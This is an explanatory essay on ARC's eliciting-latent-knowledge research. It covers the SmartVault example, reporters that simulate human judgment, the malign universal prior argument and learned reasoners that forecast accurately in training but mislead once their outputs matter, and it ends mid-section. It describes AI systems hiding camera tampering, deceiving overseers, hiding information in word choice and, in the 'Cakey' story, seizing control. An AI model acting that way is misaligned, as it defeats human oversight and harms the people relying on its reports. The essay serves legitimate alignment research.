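# Adversarial Predictors in Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Worst-Case Alignment

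## The predictor, the reporter and how a predictor could work against its users

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows about the world, including what its sensors do not show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in December 2021. ARC is a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It wants a solution that holds in the worst case, meaning however the model reasons internally. The model might, for example, contain a reasoner with its own aims that forecasts accurately because people act on accurate forecasts. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, described a version of that possibility in 2016.

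### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves. The most effective plans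 may be far too complicated for a person to follow, but anyone can recognise a video of a diamond sitting on its pedestal.

A search for actions that lead to good-looking video will also find actions that make the video misleading. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, or swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, scores as well as a plan that keeps the thief out. The predictor can still be correct when this happens, because it predicts what the camera will show, and the camera does show what looks like a diamond.

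The owner could install more cameras, including some that monitor the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but do not want to rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors together, and having to add sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI seems dangerous and unstable to them. They would rather get the information from the predictor, which has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast the footage correctly after the camera stops showing the real room.

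The predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. The main one is a feature of the model's computation that lowers prediction error because it reliably tracks the fact in question. They also consider only questions with unambiguous answers, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", which has a clear answer even when the theft itself is beyond human understanding. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra gave the example of a robber who uses complicated new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera. People might never understand how the technology worked, but they would understand that the diamond was gone.

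### Two reporters that pass the same training

The designers attach a reporter, which answers human questions using the predictor's internal computation. In the simplest picture, the predictor first works out what is going on and then turns the result into a video, and the reporter branches off after the first stage. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are confident of the truth. For example, a weak AI could run the vault for a while, so that any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for everyone to spot. The designers hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

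Christiano and colleagues show how this can go wrong by imagining that the predictor and the human both make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can compute probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Two quite different reporters can connect these nets.

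The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. Here it would go through the predictor's points in space, find the diamond and set the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and answers with what a human would conclude from them.

Suppose the owner asks each of them, "Is the diamond in the room?" If nobody breaks in, both answer yes. If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, both answer no. Under another plan, the thief first fixes a screen over the lens that shows an undisturbed diamond, and then takes the real one. The direct translator answers no because the predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the thief's bag, but the human simulator answers yes because a person looking at that footage would believe the diamond was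 safe.

The training set contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score, and the score doesn't determine which one training will find. If the people who label the data make even one mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores slightly higher than the other reporter. Once a human simulator is in place, the search again selects for plans that fool people.

No part of the system described so far has goals. The predictor forecasts video as well as it can, the human simulator is a function that happens to fit the labels, and the search selects for high scores. Another difficulty arises if the predictor's forecasts serve some purpose other than accuracy. The clearest argument that this could happen comes from the theory of ideal prediction.

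### The universal prior and the argument that it is malign

A prior is a set of weights over hypotheses, chosen before any data come in. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose someone gives weight 999/1000 to the hypothesis that a stream of bits comes from a fair coin, and 1/1000 to the hypothesis that every bit is a 1. Each 1 halves the weight of the coin hypothesis relative to the all-ones hypothesis. After ten 1s the two are about level, and after twenty the all-ones hypothesis leads by roughly a thousand to one. Better predictions can thus make up for a lower prior, and both are convenient to measure in bits, with one bit for each factor of two.

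The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, takes every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program $\ell$ bits long weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs that print it. The prior predicts what follows 0101 by comparing the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. No algorithm can compute these totals exactly, but theorists treat the prior as an ideal of prediction with unlimited computing power.

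In this ideal, programs are compared only by length, regardless of running time. Oddly, a program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning may well be shorter than one that simulates a single planet, because the laws and starting state of a universe can be simpler to write down than the present state of the Earth.

Christiano argued in his 2016 blog post that the universal prior is malign, meaning that much of its weight may be on programs whose inhabitants are trying to influence whoever uses it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument more fully, starting with an analogy in which the shortest program for a given output works in a way nobody had in mind. In a version of Python where the programmer must type every character ten times, the shortest program for nearly any task passes ordinary Python code, as quoted text, to the built-in function that executes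 text. If this version had a security property that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would lose it.

In the universal prior, a program that works against its users could be a simulation of another universe containing intelligent agents. Simple rules can produce complex behaviour. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a few fixed rules, takes only a few bytes to specify in a suitable language. Xu guesses that a simple universe in which intelligent agents eventually appear, together with a rule for reading output from some spot in it, would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Agents in such a universe might discover how simple their physics is. They would then have reason to think that their world contributes to the universal prior, and that what happens at certain easily specified places counts as a prediction about another world. If they want influence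 there, they can work out who consults the universal prior and about what, take control of those places, and output exactly the bits that the other civilisation's sensors are about to record. Updating then raises the weight of their program relative to every program that predicts less well. When the other civilisation faces a decision they care about, they output whatever prediction will lead it to choose what they want.

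An honest program, one that simulates our own universe and reads off the sensor, may not outweigh all this, because it has to single out one sensor, on one planet, at one time, and specifying that takes a great many bits. The agents have no interest in predicting everything, so they can save some of those bits by concentrating on worlds where people use the universal prior for important decisions, and where the version in use happens to favour the agents' own universe. (There are many versions because what counts as a short program depends on the programming language.) Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a favourable version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough. Together, these guesses give the agents an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. Their eventual betrayal adds nothing to the program's length, because it follows from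 their own reasoning and doesn't have to be written into the code.

Xu acknowledges that these numbers are rough, and critics dispute several steps of the argument, though Cole Wyeth, a longtime sceptic, now partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In this argument, a malign hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the data that contains a goal-directed reasoner, which predicts well in order to gain influence over later decisions. The hypothesis fits past data as well as the truth does, so we cannot detect it from those data.

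*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which people give an ideal predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They act on the forecast immediately to get the benefit of the year's thought without the wait. A reasoner inside a malign hypothesis could shape that forecast to influence the people reading it. The predictor could reduce the hypothesis's weight only after the real bits arrive a year later, when the people have already acted.

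### A reasoner that training produces

Developers train predictors with gradient descent rather than by weighing every possible program. Gradient descent starts from a network with roughly random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. This process still has something like a prior, because many parameter settings would fit the training data and gradient descent reaches some of them more readily than others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano calls the implicit prior of neural networks "wrong" and says it makes them need more data and generalise in ways that people do not endorse. This does not imply that the prior favours the same hypotheses as the universal prior, including malign ones.

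With trained networks, the worry comes instead from learned optimizers, which are trained models that search over plans, computations or models while producing their output. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that has an internal model of the world and a scratch pad for calculations. Before forecasting what the camera will show, it uses the internal model to choose the scratch-pad calculations it expects to lead to the lowest loss. They also describe a predictor that recognises what kinds of objects are in a scene and then trains a small special-purpose model, on the spot, to simulate them faster. Gradient descent could arrive at either design simply because it forecasts better.

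Neither of these is hostile. A learned optimizer that searches only for accurate forecasts may be hard to interpret, but it is not working against anyone. A Model could work against its users if its search aims at some outcome in the world and accurate forecasting is only a means to it. During training, such a model would have good reason to forecast well, since gradient descent would otherwise alter it, and its loss would look the same as that of a model with no such aim. It could behave differently once its forecasts began to guide real decisions. Christiano and colleagues note that Christiano's path to the central sub-problem of ELK began with this "more ominous failure case", in which gradient descent produces a competent consequentialist, a capable agent that selects its outputs for their effects. A predictor is malign if its outputs depend largely on such a learned reasoner or on a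 malign hypothesis.

The two routes lead to similar behaviour but rest on different premises. The universal prior contains manipulative reasoners because it contains every program, and the only dispute is over how much weight they carry. They can also think for as long as they like, because the prior doesn't penalize running time. In a trained network, gradient descent has to build the reasoner, which must fit inside the network and think with the computation available for a forecast, so it can't simulate universes. But it doesn't have to guess from another universe who might use the forecasts, since the training data may contain a good deal about those people. Someone can therefore reject the 2016 argument entirely and still worry about learned optimizers, or accept it and doubt that it applies to real networks.

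In the SmartVault example, a benign predictor's forecast video is its best estimate of what the camera will record, and the facts missing from the video are somewhere in its computation for a good reporter to translate. A malign predictor might forecast a safe diamond for a plan that opens the doors, and do this only once, when it matters. Even a faithful translation of its internals would be less reassuring, because a capable enough predictor could have chosen what to compute with the reporter in mind. A training method that finds the direct translator for every benign predictor might therefore still fail on a malign one. ARC tests proposals in a game where one plausible failure defeats a proposal, so it cannot dismiss this case merely as improbable. This raises the question of whether a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge must work even when the predictor is an adversary.

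## How ARC tests a proposal and why it demands the worst case

ARC judges a proposal by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. One person can play both roles. Christiano describes his research as alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might work and a story about how it fails.

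A round, as Christiano and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the human each model the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, for example by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it.

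If the builder wins that last argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy.

The obvious strategy for the SmartVault, training the reporter on easy questions and hoping it stays honest on hard ones, fails ARC's test. The hope is reasonable, because the predictor already has to work out what is happening in the vault, and translating that into human language may be the most natural way to answer. But the breaker proposes a case where the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. The builder wants training to produce the direct translator, but it could produce the human simulator instead, which would score just as well.

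The builder can still object that the test case is unrealistic. Real networks surely don't do tidy inference in one large Bayes net. They might rely on shortcuts and correlations, switch models between situations, or use algorithms nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues accept this but keep the test case, because a predictor could plausibly reason about some parts of the world with something like a Bayes net, and nothing in the case is logically or physically impossible. They would also find it odd if a method worked on messy predictors but failed on a tidy one, where it is easier to see what an honest reporter would do. The builder could win by showing that gradient descent would find the direct translator, but nothing in the strategy favours the direct translator, so the breaker wins.

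In another round, the builder tries to get better labels. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons only in human terms but checks for all hundred flaws. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

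### What counts as a counterexample

A wrong answer doesn't by itself defeat a strategy. The breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, and Christiano and colleagues break this down into three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model could predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
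- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete in the world, and the situation should be a clear instance of tampering, say, and not a borderline one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a plan will replace the real one with a convincing fake. If the predictor can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room", a reporter that answers "the diamond is still in the room" meets all three conditions.

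The conditions let the players avoid most arguments about the nature of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues would count it as real progress if the only remaining failures were cases where people could reasonably disagree about whether the model knew better. The conditions also place no requirement on the predictor's goals. A counterexample could use a malign predictor that hides a theft on purpose or a benign predictor with a human simulator attached, but the benign case is much easier to describe in detail.

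### Why a plausible failure is enough

Christiano counts a failure story as plausible if he sees no contradiction with anything he knows about the real world, even if he doesn't think it likely. He thought an AI would probably at some point hack the cameras that people use to judge it, but he was willing to use much stranger stories.

Filling in the details sometimes shows that a story is impossible. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI makes its predictions by simulating the world atom by atom. He noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible at that level of detail. In a revised version that held up, the AI reasons about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way but still uses concepts that people don't have. This version caused the same problem for the proposal he was testing.

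ARC demands the worst case mainly because it fears that AI will improve quickly. An alignment method that works on systems about as capable as people could stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has found a replacement. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen to any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, and that clear warnings may come only when the danger is already close. In a December 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that it would take between one and five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. He argued that the cost of getting a given result from AI halves roughly every year, and that once AI systems do the work of researchers and labourers, halving their cost is much like doubling the workforce.

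ARC also demands the worst case because it is convenient. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in toy cases too. Christiano doubts that a method that fails on simple networks will work on real ones because they are more complex. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but it is less likely that every part will be.

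"Worst case" has a looser meaning here than in computer science. A theorist can write down the exact graph that defeats a graph algorithm, but nobody can completely specify a story about the world. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree. He compares his approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security. At best he expects convincing arguments for safety rather than a proof, plus some years in which people try to think of a plausible failure and can't. This is weaker protection against a malign predictor than against a benign one, because a capable adversary might find a failure that the breaker missed.

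### Why a solution has to be competitive

People could avoid the problem by refusing to build systems that choose plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems will be very effective, in which case there will be strong incentives to build them and somebody may deploy one despite the risk. They therefore want a solution that is competitive with an ordinary model that developers train without any safety method, which their formal problem statement calls the unaligned benchmark. Compared with this benchmark, the model that can also answer questions must need a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and predict about as well.

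This requirement settles the round in which the builder proposes AI assistants that would run experiments, weigh arguments and explain the results until people understood whatever the predictor understands. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest. The breaker answers that gradient descent may learn some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less compute than training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The builder's strategy might work with unlimited compute, but with only as much as the benchmark uses, the predictor could rely on facts that neither the people nor their assistants ever learn.

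Christiano and colleagues don't set an exact limit on the extra resources a safe method can use. Christiano has written that it matters a great deal whether a safe method needs 1.01 times the resources of an unsafe one or 101 times, and that researchers would have to measure this in experiments.

### How the adversary led to ontology mismatch

Most of the counterexamples in the 2021 document involve a benign predictor, but Christiano arrived at them by thinking about an adversarial one. He began with the competent consequentialist that gradient descent might produce and looked for a way to learn what such an agent would know without creating it.

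Christiano and colleagues explain the idea with Cakey, an AI trained to bake cakes that are scored from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. When Cakey becomes intelligent enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. The alternative to training Cakey is to search for instructions that would let people, with help from AI assistants, bake cakes as good as Cakey's would have been. This applies imitative generalization, a method of searching for the explanation that lets humans predict the data best.

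However, the best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation". That would be enough for an agent that only cares about something easy to read off the simulation, such as its own future observations. But people want to know whether anyone gets hurt, or whether the diamond is in the room, and the simulation may contain nothing they recognise as a person or a diamond. Even with a perfect copy of the agent's model, they might be unable to tell whether a plan was dangerous. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor's concepts don't translate easily into human ones. The problem doesn't depend on there being an agent, so it remained after Christiano tried to do without one.

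The prize contest that ARC ran after publishing the problem followed the same order of priorities. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* advised entrants not to worry about cases where the original predictor had learned optimization beyond ordinary inference, because the problem already seemed hard without it. But they did have to worry about training schemes that would themselves encourage learned optimization. ARC also warned them about a general move for the breaker, "get what you train for". If a strategy trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker should imagine a model that deliberately works out how to minimise it. Entrants therefore couldn't assume that the reporter was benign, even though they could assume this of the predictor.

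This division of labour has a drawback, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They see two main difficulties in ELK: ontology identification (finding the translation when there is a mismatch) and learned optimization. They are sceptical of research that assumes one away to work on the other, because it could miss the hardest part. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, and if it was nearer 5%, the contest addressed a small part of the problem.

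### The odds, the contest and what came after

Earlier in 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that appears to work in the worst case, though he admitted that this rested largely on intuition. In the December document, Christiano and his colleagues say they disagree about the prospects for ELK. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would change their picture of the problem within a year. All three were optimistic about reaching a more modest goal by the end of 2022, either being well on the way to a solution or understanding much better what makes the problem difficult.

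The contest invited outsiders to play the builder. Any proposal that forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample would win $5,000. A proposal could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. Entrants had to deal with all the existing counterexamples at once, or argue that some of them could not occur together. In one counterexample, the plan disconnects the cameras from the world and replaces their input with a convincing simulation, so no later action could reveal the tampering.

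The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. After the contest closed in February 2022, ARC counted 197 proposals in total. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, but ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It lists the same figures on its site.

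A proposal could win a prize without working. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter for giving answers that help another AI with some task. ARC gave an honourable mention to entries that a reporter could beat just by hiding information in its choice of words, because ARC thinks that trick is essentially always available. Entries that prevented this won prizes, since the breaker then needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world to defeat them.

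ARC was surprised by how many people had converged on the same ideas, most of which it had already considered. It may have already found most of the approaches that people readily think of. But the entrants had all read the same long document full of worked examples, so the overlap is weak evidence that few other approaches exist.

By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a worst-case solution nor a test case that convinced it none could exist, but it had changed its approach. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond and the cameras, and tries to use how the model arrives at a prediction to tell whether that prediction is ordinary or involves tampering. ARC later described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, with formal verification, which proves that programs have certain properties.

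In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal again, to understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he credited most of this to the more concrete goal. ARC reached a version of that goal in 2026. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, without running it. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than sampling.

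The networks in that result have random weights and haven't learned anything, so they have no latent knowledge to report. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the methods will have to handle trained networks before they are of practical use. ARC has also launched another contest, to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC can measure how close an estimate is to a network's average output, whereas entrants in 2022 had to persuade ARC that their proposals avoided a list of imagined failures.

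ARC still has the larger ambition. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first round of the ELK contest, remains vice-president of research. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the agenda.

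### Whether the standard is too strict

A strategy can lose the game because of a predictor that nobody will ever build, even if it would work on every model anyone ever trains. Even training on easy questions might work, and ARC acknowledged in the contest rules that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues report that many machine-learning researchers distrust alignment theory in general because it lacks good feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. They say they share many of these concerns.

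ARC replies that it can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one, and that some of the failures it worries about are hard to produce in models that are still too weak. Its best guess at a practical approach would still use many of the ideas that the breaker defeated, and knowing how a method can fail helps experimenters decide what to look for. Christiano wants theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

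This is a good reason to play the game, but a weaker reason to treat its results as final. Testing a method on paper takes little work because it only checks whether the method could fail. It doesn't estimate how often the method would fail, which a developer choosing between two imperfect methods needs to know. Christiano and colleagues also argue that aiming for the worst case narrows the search, but this helps only if a method that works in the worst case exists. The argument from speed depends on a forecast. If AI takes decades to go from very useful to superhuman, or if methods fail visibly while the stakes are still small, people will have time to repair them as they go.

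The strict standard is easiest to justify when the predictor might be malign. With a benign predictor, an experimenter can set up cases where the true answer is known, hide it from the people who label the data, and see whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator. Good results wouldn't rule out a malign predictor that behaves well until its forecasts matter. The breaker can use this argument only if training could plausibly produce such a predictor, and the builder can dispute that in the fifth step.

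## Deciding whether a trained predictor could be adversarial

Before testing a proposal against a malign predictor, an evaluator has to decide whether training could plausibly produce one. Christiano's 2016 argument doesn't settle this, because it is about an idealized predictor that no computer can run. His more general 2020 argument depends less on other universes and more on the fact that learning systems often start from a prior that is worse than one they could learn.

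### Why a poor prior favours a reasoner

A prior $P$ is universal if, for every computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $P(x) > c\,Q(x)$ for all possible data $x$. The constant limits how much worse $P$ can do than $Q$. If $c$ is $2^{-100}$, for example, $P$ loses at most 100 bits more than $Q$, however long the data go on. That difference hardly matters with endless data, but it can determine which hypothesis has the highest posterior probability when data are limited.

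Such a prior can include the truth about the world directly, as a program that describes the world and computes what the sensors will record. It can also include the truth indirectly, through a program that is a reasoner with its own prior and works out from the data what the world is like. The indirect program has to include the reasoner, but it can leave out whatever the reasoner can infer.

Christiano thinks the indirect route will usually win for realistic data. Weighting programs by their length, as the original prior does, is a crude way to form expectations, and an agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could improve on it just by thinking. It could consider only worlds that explain why it exists and where its choices matter, which rules out the vast majority of programs. It could also ask which ways of describing a world are sensible, whereas the original prior uses whatever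 programming language it started with. The agent's prior would then give the real world a much higher probability than the original prior does.

Suppose the direct explanation of some data takes 120 bits. Specifying a reasoner takes only 60, and the reasoner's own prior gives the true explanation a weight of $2^{-40}$. The indirect explanation, which reaches the truth through the reasoner, therefore takes 100 bits and starts with an advantage of $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. If the two explanations predict equally well, updating never changes that ratio. But if the reasoner took 90 bits to specify, the indirect explanation would take 130, and the direct explanation would lead by about a thousand to one. The argument works only if specifying the reasoner takes fewer bits than the 80 saved by using its prior.

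Nothing so far makes the reasoner hostile. Christiano next argues that the simplest good reasoners will be goal-directed, meaning that they will be trying to predict well. An agent may do this because it wants accurate predictions, or because they help it get something else, as they would for a wide range of goals. Suppose one reasoner wants accuracy for its own sake, and fifteen others that are just as short want other things. As long as accuracy serves all sixteen, they fit the data equally well, and the fifteen keep 15/16 of the group's combined weight. Once nobody can check the predictions, those fifteen may have no reason to be accurate.

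Christiano's remedy is to give the learning system a prior so good that no reasoner inside the system can do better. If the outer prior in the example had given the truth a weight of $2^{-40}$ from the start, the direct explanation would have taken 40 bits and the reasoner's route would still have taken 100. The direct explanation would then have been favored by a factor of $2^{60}$, whereas in the original example the reasoner was favored by $2^{20}$. The outer prior only has to be good enough that the system can't learn another one that predictably outperforms it. Christiano called finding such a prior "plan A". He was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance it would matter.

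Counting bits is the hardest step to carry over to a trained network. Program length sets the weights in the universal prior, but nobody knows what plays that role in gradient descent. A network has the same number of parameters whether or not it contains a reasoner, and gradient descent has to reach the reasoner through small changes that mostly lower the loss. Christiano still expects something similar. He thinks a system that learns to answer informal questions in ordinary language is very likely to arrive at an agent that reasons about how people use words. This makes the case plausible, but it gives no estimate of how often training would produce such an agent.

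### Whether a reasoner can outdo the search that contains it

*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, objects to the original argument because nobody can compute the universal prior, including the reasoners inside a program. They can't run the prior or simulate a civilisation that does. They can only study a computable substitute, such as the approximation that a civilisation with ordinary computers might use. They influence the universal prior because their program is part of it, but that doesn't imply that they influence the substitute.

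They would also struggle to finish the necessary simulation in time. Suppose the substitute works by running many programs, including the one the reasoners live in. To find out what it will predict, they have to simulate another world, the prediction machine in that world, and a copy of their own universe inside the machine. Each layer slows the simulation, so by the time the innermost copy reaches the moment when the machine reads its output, the reasoners have already passed that moment and can no longer change what they wrote. They might guess some things in advance, such as that the machine will read again from a place it has read before. Choosing what to write there is much harder, because they would have to forecast another civilisation's affairs over an extremely long period.

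A civilisation that wanted useful predictions would probably favour programs that finish quickly. The reasoners' universe may be simple to describe, but it is very slow to run, so a practical predictor would give it little weight. In nostalgebraist's view, the reasoners can analyse practical predictors but can influence only the universal prior, which they can't analyse. The argument that they could manipulate a predictor requires that understanding it well enough to do so takes less computing power than using it. Presentations of the argument had not explained why it would.

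A commenter replied that such gaps are everywhere, because almost any problem has algorithms of very different efficiency. A malign hypothesis only has to use a more efficient algorithm than the outer search. The commenter compared such a hypothesis to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of all ten. The commenter conceded that an induction method that made the best possible use of its computing power should not have this problem, since nothing inside it could predict better than the alternatives.

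In response, nostalgebraist questioned whether we can learn much about approximations from the ideal case. An approximate predictor would contain reasoners studying a rougher predictor, which might contain reasoners studying a still rougher one, and the errors could change the outcome completely. Similarly, in fluid dynamics, a model that ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing gets the wing's behaviour badly wrong. The commenter replied with the counterexample of a chess program, which has to model an opponent who is modelling it, yet can play quite well while treating the moves deep in its search as random. The commenter took this as a reason to start by assuming that approximations don't change the conclusion, but didn't claim to have proved it.

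An evaluator can apply one condition from this exchange to trained networks, which is that the reasoner has to predict more efficiently than the process that found it. Gradient descent is probably inefficient enough to allow this, since neural networks need so much data. A network that learned a better way of learning, and used it while making each forecast, could have lower loss than one that relied only on what gradient descent had stored in its parameters. But this only shows that a learned reasoner would be useful, not that it would have any goal other than accurate forecasts.

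Another participant in the discussion thought the argument held together but doubted that it applies to real AI. In their view, it seems to need a system with a crude component that guesses which universe it is in, and then acts on the guess without checking whether someone has manipulated it. A language model trained further by trial and error would be unlikely to reason so naively. The reply was that the universal prior is an extreme case of a common problem, and that game-playing programs show a milder case. Such a program searches possible moves and uses a learned estimate of how good each position is. If training constrains the estimate too weakly, it can far overvalue something that is usually a means to an end, such as money. The search then considers only plans that bring in a lot of money, and the system behaves as if money were its goal, even though its stated goal is exactly right.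 This example involves no other universe and no attempt to deceive anyone, so it supports the general worry about poor priors better than the worry about an adversary.

### Induction with limits on length and time

Making an uncomputable prior finite is one way to avoid its problems. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a commenter proposed giving equal weight to all programs up to some length $N$ and stopping each one after $T$ steps. The resulting predictor is computable and keeps a version of the usual guarantee. Its total loss is at most about $K$ bits more than that of any predictor that fits within these limits and takes $K$ bits to specify. The commenter thought this predictor behaved sanely and used it as a mental model of advanced AI.

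Others were less reassured, partly because a time limit usually excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating physics in full takes far too long. Every remaining program is some kind of shortcut, and one very good shortcut might be an efficient reasoner with a sensible prior. The proposer doubted that a general reasoner running some program would ever be the shortest way to implement that program. The critic answered that many reasoners take fewer bits to describe than even a moderately complex world does. In the earlier example, the reasoner took 60 bits and the direct explanation took 120.

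They also disagreed about the guarantee, which limits total error over all the data but doesn't control when the errors happen. A reasoner with its own aims could predict extremely well on average and save a deliberate mistake for when it would be useful. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why bounds on prediction error would rule this out. The proposer pointed again to the bound, which the critic already knew. Limiting length and time therefore excludes reasoners that need to simulate whole universes, but not all reasoners.

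### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to think that the universal prior assigns probabilities correctly. If it gives serious weight to the possibility that its observations come from a simulation, he thought, then people should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind in 2025 after conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

The universal prior has no built-in assumption that a predictor is computing it, so it covers observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust just as it covers those from a robot's sensor. People know that whatever makes predictions about their universe must be part of that universe, but specifying this under the prior takes extra bits. Wyeth imagines one universe, Predictoria, where people use the prior to make decisions, and another, Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence them. Adversaria's inhabitants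 can save many of those bits by simulating only decision-makers, as the agents in the 2016 argument do.

The comparison then depends on whether that saving is larger than the number of bits needed to describe Adversaria's physics. Wyeth isn't sure, but thinks it can't be much larger, because intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria, so a description of its physics needs few extra bits to pick out an intelligent observer. He now sees no obvious logical flaws in the argument, but it relies on many assumptions about Adversaria. Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late moment in its history takes extra bits. The inhabitants must care about other universes, have a great deal of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't easily predict. Predictoria must be computable and able to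 work out what Adversaria wants.

Adversaria's hypothesis also becomes a little less likely each time an important decision passes without the interference it predicts. Wyeth expects Predictoria to learn eventually that it isn't in such a simulation, but this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, and he doesn't know whether the question matters for alignment at all. A robot in our universe could use only an approximation to the prior, to which the argument may or may not apply.

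### An honest predictor that other people can steer

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In his story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

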